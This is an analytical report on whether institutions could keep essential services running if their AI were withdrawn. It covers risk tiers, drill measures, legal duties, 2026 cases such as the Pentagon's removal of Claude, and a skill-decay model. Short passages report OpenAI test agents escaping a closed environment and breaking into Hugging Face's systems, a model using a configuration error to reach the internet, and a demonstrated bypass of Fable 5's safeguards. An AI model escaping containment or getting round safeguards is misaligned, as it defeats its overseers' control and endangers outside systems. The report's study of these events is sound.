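| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without it and regularly test the fallback |
| 3 | Less critical, but irreducible | Contain it and watch for it becoming critical |
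| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

The payments model that replaced a bank's rules engine is in Tier 1 if the bank has scrapped the old rules, but it would move to Tier 2 if the bank maintained a set of rules. In another of Shelby's examples, a single supplier's model runs a customer-service assistant, several internal tools and a system that analyses new customers' documents. Perhaps none of these uses is critical alone, but the supplier's failure would affect them all at once. The firm would notice this only when it reached the fifth step.

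A component can change tier while the AI stays the same, as in Shelby's third example, a customer-service assistant backed by a staffed contact centre. Suppose customers send 10,000 queries a day and the assistant answers 8,000. The firm has decided that it must answer at least 6,000 a day if the assistant fails. It employs 150 people who can each answer 50 a day, or 7,500 in total, so the assistant is in Tier 2.

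But the 2,000 queries that people normally answer take only 40 employees, so cutting the other 110 looks like an easy way to save money. The firm cuts the contact centre to 100 people, who could answer only 5,000 queries. Unless another supplier could step in quickly, the assistant is now in Tier 1. The AI share is still 80%, and the written plan still relies on the contact centre to take over.

Firms routinely name human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby counts it as protection only if the firm staffs it, the staff can still work without the AI, and they practise doing so often enough. Shelby calls a fallback that doesn't meet these conditions "fictional", and the firm should then treat the AI as irreducible, however its register classifies it.

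The framework has limits, some of which Shelby acknowledges. The grading is qualitative, and nobody has calibrated the boundaries between tiers. Shelby suggests developing a numerical score based on the time and effort needed to replace a component. The three examples are invented, and the paper doesn't test the grades on data from real firms. Two assessors might put the same component in different tiers, and components in Tier 1 might not cause worse disruption than those in Tier 2. Firms would also struggle to monitor a rented model for wrong answers, because they can't see inside it and the supplier may change it without notice. Shelby wants firms to test their fallbacks "regularly" but doesn't specify how often, for how long or what counts as a pass.

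### The missing legal duty

Continuity rules for US hospitals, power companies and banks cover emergency operations, incident response and recovery. Perez found that none requires an organisation to be able to deliver its service without AI.

AI laws don't require institutions to test whether they can go back to manual operation either. Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems may use backup plans to make the systems robust, but don't have to. The proposed AI Kill Switch Act would make the US Secretary of Homeland Security consider requiring companies to be able to move an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI model. But an earlier version is still AI, so switching to it would help only if the fault was new.

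The UK rules behind Shelby's framework come closer, because they require a firm to keep its important services within tolerance whatever technology those services use. But a bank could probably satisfy the rules by arranging to switch to another AI supplier, which would not help if all AI systems were withdrawn.

Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should have a duty to the people they serve to keep essential services running when AI is interrupted. They would have to maintain only a defined minimum, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or keep water flowing. Each sector would have its own minimum, because interruptions do more harm in some sectors than in others. The supervising authority would need a similar plan, so that it could still work after ordering the shutdown of an AI system it used.

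A defined minimum would also give drills a pass mark. If the rules required a benefits office to decide 40% of its normal claims without AI, a drill could show whether the office can do so. Without such a rule, the office can choose its own standard after seeing the result.

### What a drill should record

Drills are useful as an indicator only if organisations record the same things each time. The table shows four measures and possible results from a five-day drill at an imaginary benefits office that normally decides 1,000 claims a day.

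| Measure | How the office would measure it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to switch over | Time from the order to stop the AI until staff decide the first claim by hand | 6 hours |
| Share of normal service sustained | Claims decided by hand on a full day, divided by 1,000 | 45% |
| Error rate | Wrong decisions in a recheck of 200 claims | 8%, against 3% with AI |
| Days before staff are exhausted | Full days before output or accuracy starts to fall | 3 days |

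The time to switch over and the share of service sustained describe the start of the recovery curve. *Twelve Quick Tips for Managing IT Disasters in Small Research Software Teams* (2026) recommends timing recovery tests and comparing the results with a target. If restoring a database takes four hours and the target is two, the team should either speed up the recovery or change the target. Either is reasonable for a small team, but a regulator should collect the recovery time itself, because a firm that keeps relaxing its target will always pass.

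Drills need to measure the error rate because staff could maintain 100% of normal service by approving every claim without reading it. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that software can still compile when the scanners that check it for security flaws have failed, so production can continue without the check. It recommends specifying an error that an organisation must catch, then assessing whether its existing experts and planned training would be enough to keep catching it until help arrives. In the paper's numerical illustration, an organisation detects 99.3% of errors with the most informative automated checker and 86.8% with the least informative. Both figures apply while the checker is working, so a drill would have to measure the detection rate without it.

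A short drill can easily miss staff exhaustion. Keeping one person on duty at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week. Two people on alternating 12-hour shifts can cover that, but each works 84 hours a week. At 40 hours each, the site would need 4.2 people. A site with two people could pass a one-day drill and be in serious trouble by the second week.

*The Best AI System Is Not the One That Never Fails*, an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, suggests that a control room should occasionally work without part of its AI to learn which decisions slow down, which need extra approval and which operations must stop. It also recommends testing what evidence operators would need before restoring the AI's authority.

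### Rehearsals in other fields

Power companies have planned for a comparable loss. Their control rooms monitor and operate distant substations through computer systems called SCADA. FERC, a US energy regulator, reviewed plans for restoring power after a blackout (FERC, 2016). Its staff then studied how utilities would manage if SCADA failed too, and cited the 2015 cyberattack on Ukraine's power grid as one reason to prepare.

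FERC (2017) reports that all eight utilities in the study said they could still restore power, though more slowly and with more people. Staff would travel to substations, read the voltages and report them to the control room. At some utilities, employees called "pinners" would put coloured pins in paper diagrams to show which lines were live. Most utilities expected to use 12-hour shifts, with a limit of 16 hours in an emergency.

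These answers are encouraging, but the eight utilities were volunteers, and the study team had looked for utilities it considered competent. The team also relied on documents and interviews rather than blacking out a grid. Some utilities planned to have maintenance and construction crews monitor substations. After a training session without SCADA, one of these utilities decided that such crews needed periodic refresher training. FERC recommended that every utility responsible for restoring power practise doing so without SCADA.

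US grid operators must take part in restoration training every year. White & Case's *NERC FFT Reports* describes a utility that could not verify that three of its operators had done so in 2011. One had missed the training, but the regional regulator judged the risk minimal because that operator had attended drills in the previous two years and completed 32 hours of other emergency training. The annual rule makes it easy to check who has practised, but attendance records don't measure how well anyone performed.

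The US Air Force ran a more realistic test on 11 December 2019, when the centre that manages about 134 transport and refuelling flights a day worked for 24 hours without its computer networks. Air Force Times' *What happens if the Air Force's command center for all its tankers and cargo planes gets hacked?* (2019) reports that landline phones were one of the few ways left to communicate. Staff had printouts of the daily briefing, which listed missions for the next 24 hours and beyond, so the drill may have tested their ability to carry out an existing plan more than their ability to make a new one. A senior commander thought that taking back control of the missions afterwards would be as hard as handing them to other centres, so a drill should also time the return to normal.

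Hospitals have downtime procedures for when electronic records fail, typically using paper forms to order tests and record treatment. They can practise these on one ward at a time, which would be a sensible way to begin AI drills too. But success with paper forms would be little evidence that staff could manage without AI that makes medical judgements. A nurse can record a blood pressure as accurately on paper as on a screen, but a doctor who is used to AI marking growths during colonoscopies may find fewer without it.

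*From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (2026) proposes exercises for factories hit by ransomware, which locks a company's computers until it pays. Each exercise covers one limited production task. A bakery, for example, might have to resume making a single kind of loaf instead of restoring its whole scheduling system. Staff would have to work out what the task depends on, check that they could safely reconnect the machinery, and decide whether limited production was justified. A water company could similarly rehearse maintaining the pressure in one district without the AI that schedules its pumps.

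In CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), nine cybersecurity agencies from seven countries advise operators of industrial plants to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control. The advice is not legally binding. The agencies also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need during a failure. If that happened, staff could not use the manual fallback even if the plant had one.

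### Drills that remove AI

No institution appears to have published results from a drill in 2025 or 2026 in which it ran a whole service without its AI. Most published exercises about AI are tabletop exercises, in which people discuss an imaginary crisis. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, found that international negotiations moved too slowly during the simulated crisis and that governments depended on whatever information the AI developer chose to share. These findings help show who would decide to withdraw an AI system, but not whether services could manage without it.

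The Australian government's *Test your scenario* offers organisations guided discussions of AI failures. *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* describes a half-day U.S. Army event about adopting AI faster, which is almost the opposite of practising how to withdraw it.

TV Tech's *The Broadcast Fault Drill That Keeps New Engineers Ready to Go Live* proposes a drill in which an AI system gives a trainee broadcast engineer a confident but wrong explanation of a fault, and the trainee has to find the real cause. The drill would take 40 minutes, at a table or on isolated equipment, and would never interrupt a live broadcast. It wouldn't show whether the station could stay on air without AI.

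In *Life goes on, sort of, without AI*, the journalist AJ Jacobs (2025) describes spending 48 hours avoiding machine learning and generative AI as far as he could. His experience is a limited guide to how institutions would manage, because one person can put off work for two days without holding up thousands of customers.

Many organisations might struggle even to begin a drill. *European firms lack AI shutdown plans, survey finds* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 681 European professionals in security and related fields. Of these, 21% thought their organisation could halt an AI system within half an hour during a security incident, while 59% did not know how long it would take.

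Staff may also switch to another AI tool when their usual one is unavailable. During a recent Microsoft 365 outage, one in eleven users of Microsoft's Copilot assistant did so, according to an analysis in ITPro's *Looking for workarounds*. Two-fifths of those who switched used free accounts or tools that needed no account. An office that turned off only Copilot could therefore overestimate how well its staff work without AI. To rehearse working without any AI, it would have to block the alternatives as well.

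### What ten passes prove

Even a service that passes every drill may be less reliable than its record suggests. Suppose a service fails each drill with probability p, and that the result of one drill doesn't affect the next. The chance of passing ten in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The highest failure rate compatible with ten passes at 95% confidence is the one that would produce such a run only 5% of the time:

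(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten passes in ten drills are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. To bring that limit below 5%, the service would need 59 passes in a row, which would take almost five years of monthly drills or 59 years of annual ones. By then, many of the people who passed the early drills would have left.

A regulator could gather evidence faster by combining results from many offices. If 100 similar offices each passed one drill, the upper limit on their average failure rate would be about 3%. But a few of those offices could still have much higher failure rates.

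The four measures provide more information than a pass or fail. If an office had eight hours to switch to manual operation, and took two hours in its first drill but seven in its tenth, it could pass every drill, but the much longer switching time would clearly be a problem.

The calculation also assumes that drills resemble a real withdrawal, but managers have reasons to make them easier. A long drill disrupts the service. In the five-day example, the benefits office would leave at least 550 claims undecided each day, or 2,750 in total, and some of the claimants would need the money urgently. The office could limit the harm by removing AI from only a tenth of its claims. But it could then give the work to its best clerks or borrow people from other teams, which would be impossible if every team lost its AI.

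The office could also have clerks decide a sample of claims each week without seeing the AI's answers, while the AI continues to make the official decisions. This would measure the clerks' speed and accuracy without delaying payments. It would not measure how long the switch to manual work takes or how long staff could sustain it, so the office would still need an occasional full drill.

A regulator could keep managers from bringing in extra staff for a drill by telling the office only that it will happen within the next three months. The regulator could also choose the scenario, since a manager might choose a quiet week or a failure the office already has a good plan for. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026), which proposes ways for company boards to challenge their own AI plans, recommends "dependency stress testing" that includes simultaneous failures. A bank might have to rehearse losing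 both its AI supplier and the cloud company that hosts its backup. The results would include a list of places where the firm lacks evidence that it could recover.

The results of a test also depend on who carries it out. *Twelve Quick Tips for Managing IT Disasters in Small Research Software Teams* suggests asking the newest member of the team to follow the recovery checklist on a test copy without help. Wherever they get stuck, the instructions or the software need work. An experienced employee might fill the same gaps from memory without noticing, which would make the plan look better than it is.

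### Drills as practice

Supporters of drills can reply that a drill also helps preserve the skills it tests, as Bainbridge expected when she recommended regular hands-on control for plant operators. This makes the cost easier to justify, because the organisation is paying for training as well as a measurement. Advance notice also becomes less of a problem, because clerks who reread the manual the week before a drill will have relearned it, even though the result will overstate how ready they were.

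Drills give practice only to the people who take part. If an office with 50 clerks drills ten of them each quarter and rotates the group, 40 will have worked without AI by the end of the year. If it drills the same ten every time, the results may be better, but the other 40 will get no practice. The office should therefore report its drill results together with the share of current staff who took part in the past year.

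If drills preserve skill, a good record of passing them becomes less reliable once they stop. A service could pass ten drills, cancel the programme to save money, and keep citing its perfect record while its staff forget how to do the work manually.

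## What happened when AI was actually withdrawn

Managers can make a drill easier than a real withdrawal, so the indicators also need testing against cases where someone actually withdrew an AI system. Such cases are uncommon. Perez used two language models to classify about 1,400 reported incidents of harm from AI, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of the 1,213 that remained after screening. The few deliberate withdrawals that journalists and researchers have followed closely may therefore have been unusually easy.

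### The Pentagon removes Claude

The fullest case is the US Department of Defense's removal of Anthropic's Claude in 2026. Anthropic had announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude became the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, according to Military Times. When the two sides fell out early in 2026, no other company's models ran on those networks. The military mainly used Claude to sift large numbers of intelligence reports, find patterns and summarise them, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

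In their contract dispute, Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". Judson, Wingrove and Eastland report in *Trump directs US government agencies to stop using Anthropic products* that President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to move to another provider. Both announcements came on 27 February, the day before the US and Israel attacked Iran, and the military then used Claude in that war. The difference in notice suggests that the administration thought civilian agencies could drop Claude immediately but the military could not.

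Sources disagree about when the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the legal step that barred its products. Military Times gives 3 March. Rozouvan and Barton, in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, say Anthropic received a letter on 4 March. Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk*, quotes a 5 March statement in which the Pentagon said it had informed the company, and CBS News also dates the designation to that day. The deadline varies only slightly with the starting point. Six months from Hegseth's announcement ended in late August, and 180 days from the memo that put the order into effect ended on 2 September.

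That memo, dated 6 March, told commanders to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had the same 180 days to stop using the products in defence work. Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption, and she would consider one only for mission-critical work "where no viable alternative exists".

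Her condition resembles Shelby's definition of an irreducible component. A list of the requests would have shown which tasks commanders said they could not do without Claude, but the Pentagon doesn't seem to have published even a count. Anyone using the list would have to check these claims, because a commander who merely preferred Claude had a reason to say that nothing else would work.

### Delays and spreadsheets

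Staff and contractors told Military Times that they considered Claude better than the alternatives. A Pentagon technologist said some colleagues were "slow-rolling" its replacement because they were still using it to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. Contractors had to decide whether to commit to a new supplier or remove Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

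The court rulings gave people further reason to wait. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports that a judge in California sided with Anthropic over the government's broader restrictions on 27 August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation on 25 September. Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) adds that the majority took seriously Hegseth's argument that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make a military operation fail, which made the military's dependence on Claude part of the case for removing it.

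Some work did go back to people. An official told Military Times that in some cases staff were using tools such as Microsoft Excel for jobs Claude had done, including searching large datasets. This is the only part of the Pentagon case that resembles a full withdrawal, and nobody has published how much slower or less accurate the manual work was.

Most of the effort went into fitting other models into the same systems. The largest of these systems was Maven Smart System, Palantir software that helps the military analyse intelligence and choose targets. It included prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so Palantir needed a new model and some new software. Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement for an existing military system could take 12 to 18 months. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and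 AI officer, said in mid-March that even starting to move operations in Iran off Claude would take more than a month (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)).

In early June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A spokesperson confirmed in October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. According to MeriTalk, this was eight months after the designation.

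Accounts of when Claude left Maven are hard to reconcile. Michael said in September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago", and a Marine Corps colonel had told Rozouvan and Barton on 20 March that the Marines would not use Claude in the system. But TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI* summarises the BBC's October report, in which several people said the Pentagon was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence a week before the spokesperson's statement. They described Claude as part of Maven.

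Both accounts could be true if Palantir had replaced Claude in Maven's main workflows while analysts kept using it elsewhere. However, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University analyst and former defence official, told the BBC that Claude had been hard to remove quickly because it was deeply integrated with Maven. The BBC also found that the department had missed its August deadline. The department has not explained why.

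It is also unclear how much the military lost. Michael called the transition "great" and said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Months earlier, a contractor had told Military Times that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Michael was defending his own department's decision and the contractor a familiar tool, but the models had also changed between the two statements.

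Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes' work with Claude at home would take four hours on government systems. That comparison overstates the loss from removing Claude, because the official blamed the difference on limits of the Pentagon's unclassified AI platform, such as users being unable to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox.

### What the measures would have predicted for the Pentagon

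Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CBS News that the military was processing roughly 1,000 potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. AI's high share of this work would have been a warning that withdrawing it would cause serious disruption, but the war continued, mainly because Claude kept running while the Pentagon prepared its replacements.

Under the loss formula, the earlier service loses about $360 million if its AI stops, because it loses $4 million a day at first and recovers in a straight line over 180 days. If it instead kept its AI and replaced a tenth of it at a time over the same 180 days, with each tenth out of action for five days, it would lose $0.4 million a day during each changeover. Each changeover would cost $2 million, so all ten would cost $20 million. The loss would be one-eighteenth as large, even though the technology and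 the deadline are the same.

Michael's 90% measures how much work had moved to other models, so it is not a point on a recovery curve, which measures how much lost output returns. None of the five views includes the notice period as a measure, although it may have affected the Pentagon's losses more than anything the indicators measure. A government that discovered a dangerous fault in a model might not be willing to run it for another six months.

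Nobody has published an estimate of what withdrawing Claude would cost the Pentagon. The $200 million contract only limits what the Pentagon had agreed to pay for Claude. Anthropic says that the designation cost it billions of dollars in business, but that figure doesn't include the Pentagon's losses.

The cover ratio for target analysis would probably have been very low. If each of the 1,000 daily targets took an analyst two days without AI, the military would need 2,000 analysts to keep up. The two-day figure is only an illustration, and the withdrawal did not test the prediction because other models took over much of the work. Reports of staff using Excel suggest that people could still do some simpler tasks.

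Anthropic was the only provider on the classified networks, which gave a concentration index of 10,000, so a slow exit was likely. Counting providers in the wider market, where several companies sold models of similar quality, would have suggested a quick exit. The classified count was the better guide because a model that the military had not yet approved for classified use was not an alternative in March. A useful count of providers should therefore include only those a service could legally and technically use at once.

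Even the estimated switching time, which the Financial Stability Board recommends collecting, would have been wrong. Saunders's estimate of 12 to 18 months would have meant finishing the work between March and September 2027. The Pentagon may have shortened certification because the order came from the top, or the estimate may have applied only to the most difficult systems. A determined government can shorten the administrative part of any switching time, but it can't shorten analyst training in the same way.

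A drill without Claude could have measured the manual work and shown which of Maven's functions stopped. It would probably not have measured how long it takes to certify a new model, which determined much of the timetable. To measure that, the Pentagon would have had to rehearse changing supplier.

### Three brief withdrawals

In June 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to take down Claude Fable 5, a model the company had released publicly only three days earlier. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios report that Perez cites, whereas the Pentagon had half a year's notice. The order also covered Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. It came after someone demonstrated a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the weakness narrow and already known, but it trained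 a classifier, a model that screens requests, to block it. The company then restored access in stages, finishing 19 days after the order.

Few organisations could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days, and its users could still switch to Anthropic's older models or a competitor's. The episode therefore fits Collingridge's view that change is easy early in a technology's life. It is weak evidence about what would happen if a government gave 90 minutes' notice to withdraw a model that hospitals had used for two years.

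OpenAI has twice halted work on its own most capable models. In July 2026, agents it was testing escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its training but continued smaller training runs and work on products for customers. OpenAI later wrote that meeting higher security standards in its research had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure.

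The second pause came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, as Kahn (2026) reported in September in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and suspended internal work in which those models used tools. Training and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

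OpenAI still used AI to test its security during those 11 days. Teams of AI agents tried to escape from its research environments, and OpenAI fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training (The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)). OpenAI also expects models to do most of its security work soon. If they do, a future pause that covered all its AI would remove the tools it would use to find and repair the fault that caused the pause.

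The only measurements of people's output come from an older case, Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy within about a day. It restored the service four weeks later, after changing its privacy notices and controls. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared programmers on GitHub in Italy with those in other European countries before and after the ban.

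The first version of their study, in 2023, found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two working days and then recovered. It also found, based on Google searches and traffic on the Tor network, which hides users' locations, that the use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose. Output may therefore have recovered because people evaded the ban, not because they learned to work without ChatGPT. Time spent finding a way round the block could also explain part of the initial fall.

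The 2024 version, which covers more than 36,000 programmers, reports different results. Less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. The 50% fall is therefore a poor basis for predicting the effects of a similar ban, especially now that programmers use AI for far more of their work.

The table gives the predictions each measure would probably have produced for these three withdrawals. It leaves out drills because none of the organisations is known to have held one.

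| Measure | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's September pause | Italy's ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI share | Little disruption after a few days of use | Much slower research | Little disruption four months after ChatGPT's launch |
| Cost of an outage | Low | High, and rising with each day of delay | Low |
| People who could do the work | No shortage | Enough researchers, but slower work | No shortage |
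| Alternative providers | Quick recovery | Little help, if OpenAI would not use a rival's model for its research | Slow recovery, because ChatGPT had few close rivals |

All the measures give much the same result for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so that case can't show which measure is best. The measures differ more for OpenAI, but the company hasn't published how much research it completed during the pause. In Italy, a forecaster using the AI share would have expected less disruption than the first version of the study found, and one using the count of providers would have expected a slower recovery. But it is hard to count either as a failed prediction, because tools for evading the ban may have let many programmers keep using ChatGPT.

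### The Cursor cut-off that never happened

On 28 August 2026 OpenAI told SpaceX that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor, the coding tool SpaceX had just bought. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It proposed to end access on 12 November, giving 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. It would not provide future models in the meantime (OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*).

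On the day access was due to end, OpenAI extended it without setting a new end date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December, OpenAI announced a new agreement under which the tool, by then renamed Grok Build, would keep OpenAI's models and gain its GPT-6 family. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* says the agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output.

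Cursor already offered models from several companies, so based on the number of providers, one would have predicted an easy exit. The reversal means that nobody can check this prediction. It also doesn't prove that the exit would have been too difficult, since OpenAI may have obtained the guarantees it wanted.

Clubic relays TechCrunch's guesses about other motives. OpenAI may not have wanted to lose a popular outlet before its planned stock market listing, and SpaceX may have wanted to keep OpenAI's models in a product it had paid $60 billion for. If so, part of the resistance to the exit came from the supplier, which the indicators would miss because they focus on the customer's dependence. A supplier that depends on a service for revenue has its own reasons to keep providing it, even after announcing a safety or security concern.

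### Coping by using other AI

An optimist could fairly conclude that institutions are better at withdrawing AI than their users expect. During a war, the Pentagon removed a model from its classified systems in less time than a contractor estimated it would take to certify a single replacement. Anthropic took down its newest models within hours and restored them within three weeks. OpenAI stopped some of its most valuable work twice in one summer and autumn. Michael said the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of the dispute. The department now uses several, which should make the next provider's exit easier.

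A pessimist would reply that these institutions coped largely because other AI was available. The Pentagon replaced Claude with ChatGPT and Grok, and its use of AI may well have grown as it did so. One official told Vincent that staff now had to run work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. In July 2026 a Defense Department task force trained sailors to build AI agents. If such habits spread, withdrawing all AI would be harder in 2027 than in March 2026, even though the Pentagon has since completed the best-documented withdrawal of AI so far.

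The optimist's evidence is good for cases where a provider exits with notice and a competitor can take over, but it doesn't extend to full withdrawal. The Pentagon's use of Excel shows that some manual work was possible, but not how much or for how long. The Italian ban lasted four weeks, came when ChatGPT was new, and was easy to evade. OpenAI's pause lasted 11 days, and the company could postpone its research, which a hospital can't do with emergencies.

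The pessimist's case is also incomplete, because switching to another AI doesn't prove that an institution couldn't manage without one. The Pentagon had competing suppliers, so it had no reason to hire thousands of analysts or rebuild older software. Its choice shows only that another AI was cheaper or better than those alternatives. An institution with no AI available might have found a slower way to continue.

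Perez's incidents don't settle the matter either. Where somebody could have stopped a harmful system but did not, the analysis classified what was missing as legal authority or technical capacity, and found that it was mostly legal or institutional for economic and social harms and mostly technical for physical harms and AI agents. These categories don't show which operators had both the authority and the means to stop a system but kept it running because their service depended on it.

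Institutions could collect some of the missing evidence during future provider exits with little extra effort. In most exits, the old model will be gone for some tasks before the new one is ready. An institution could record how many of those tasks staff complete by hand each day, how many errors they make, and which tasks they leave undone. At the Pentagon, this would have meant timing the dataset searches that staff did in Excel and checking a sample of the results. The figures would cover only the tasks caught in the gap between models, but they would measure work without AI in a real withdrawal.

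## Whether lost skills return after AI is withdrawn

The Pentagon staff who went back to Excel in 2026 had searched datasets without Claude only a year or two earlier, so they probably remembered how. A hospital that had used AI for fifteen years might have few staff who remember how to work without it. If lost skills return within months, a falling cover ratio means only that a full withdrawal would be difficult at first. If they take decades to return, or never do, a falling ratio means the hospital is losing the option to withdraw.

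### A model of skill and delegation

*The enrichment paradox* makes the most detailed argument that the loss could be permanent. Its model has two quantities, each between 0 and 1. H is human capability, with 1 meaning full competence, and D is delegation, the fraction of tasks that people hand to AI. Two equations describe how they change over time:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD̄D(1 − D).

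The first part of the capability equation represents learning, at rate α. People learn only from the tasks they still do themselves (1 − D). They learn faster the more they already know (H + ε), but more slowly as they approach full competence (1 − H). The small number ε, usually 0.01, represents education that can teach people who know nothing. The second part represents forgetting, which has rate β and increases with how much people know and how much they delegate.

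In the delegation equation, K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. They also copy one another, so the equation includes the population's average delegation, D̄, and the strength of social pressure, δ. The factor D(1 − D) keeps delegation between 0 and 1.

When K is below 1, the equations have two stable states. People are either fully capable and delegate nothing (H = 1, D = 0), or have lost the skill and delegate everything (H = 0, D = 1). Which state a society settles in depends on where it starts. At K = 1, the first state stops being stable.

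The paper claims that capability collapses earlier, when K is about 0.85, based on a simulation of 100 people whose behaviour varies randomly. Their average capability stayed above 0.80 for K below 0.80, but ended at 0.594 for K = 0.85, 0.162 for K = 0.90 and 0.045 for K = 0.95.

The threshold may depend heavily on the simulation's starting conditions. Everyone starts with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI becomes better than they are once it is slightly above 0.8. The paper's tests varied five other settings, but not the starting capability, and found thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.92. In the paper's solution for people who start at 0.95 and delegate very little, capability stayed near 1 for every K below 1. The paper describes the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model, and nobody has observed it.

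The paper also simulated ways to preserve skill. At K = 0.90, requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. The paper reports this as a 92% gain, but 0.305 is still far below the starting level of 0.8. Raising final capability above 0.5, the paper's threshold for resilience, required people to do 40% of tasks without AI.

Unplanned AI failures had a similar effect in the simulation. When AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, people ended with a capability of 0.346, compared with 0.127 when it never failed. The failures help only because they force people to practise, and the simulation does not include the harm that failures would cause. A hospital could get the same benefit more safely by scheduling practice for quiet periods.

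### How long recovery takes in the equations

The claim about recovery is easy to test, because the first equation has an exact solution when people delegate nothing. Setting D = 0 removes the forgetting term:

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H).

Dividing by (H + ε)(1 − H) leaves a fraction that splits into two simpler ones:

1/[(H + ε)(1 − H)] = [1/(H + ε) + 1/(1 − H)] / (1 + ε).

Integrating from a starting capability H₀ to a target H₁ gives the time required:

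t = ln{(H₁ + ε)(1 − H₀) / [(H₀ + ε)(1 − H₁)]} / [α(1 + ε)].

For a recovery from 0 to 0.8 with ε = 0.01, the fraction inside the logarithm is 0.81/(0.01 × 0.2) = 405. Its logarithm is about 6.0, and dividing by 1.01α gives a recovery time of 5.9/α. The table gives other cases and also lists times in the simulation's units, where α is 0.05.

| Recovery | Time | Time if α = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| From 0 to 0.5 | 4.6/α | 92 |
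| From 0 to 0.8 | 5.9/α | 119 |
| From 0.5 to 0.8 | 1.4/α | 27 |
| The paper's estimate, 1/(αε) | 100/α | 2,000 |

*The enrichment paradox* estimates that capability (H) takes 2,000 units of time to climb from 0 to 0.5, which is about 22 times too long. Reaching full capability would take 2,000 units if people never learned faster than at the start, but in the model they speed up as they learn, and by H = 0.1 they are learning about ten times as fast. The paper's own simulations seem to contradict its estimate. They give recovery times of 77.8 units with ε = 0.01 and 28.0 units with ε = 0.25, which almost exactly match the model's formula for a recovery from 0.01 to 0.5.

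Recovery still starts very slowly. Reaching 0.5 takes 92 units, and about 50 of those are needed to get from 0 to 0.1. Halfway through, an institution could reasonably conclude that retraining had failed and give up.

The paper's claim that a decade of delegation would take centuries to undo is weaker. Only the paper's fit to school test scores estimates both the learning rate (α = 0.013) and the forgetting rate (β = 0.004) from data, and both rates are apparently per year. Starting from the fit's average capability of 0.64, a decade of total delegation would reduce capability to about 0.615, and about eight years without AI would restore it. Climbing from 0 to 0.8 would take about 460 years at that learning rate, but capability would take about 1,000 years of total delegation to fall from 0.64 to 0.01.

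Some skills may fade much faster. At the forgetting rate that the paper derives from the Polish colonoscopy study, a doctor who delegated everything would have almost no skill left after a decade. How quickly the skill would return depends on α, but the paper sets α to 1 and fits only β for the colonoscopy, pilot, navigation and student studies, so they provide no evidence about recovery.

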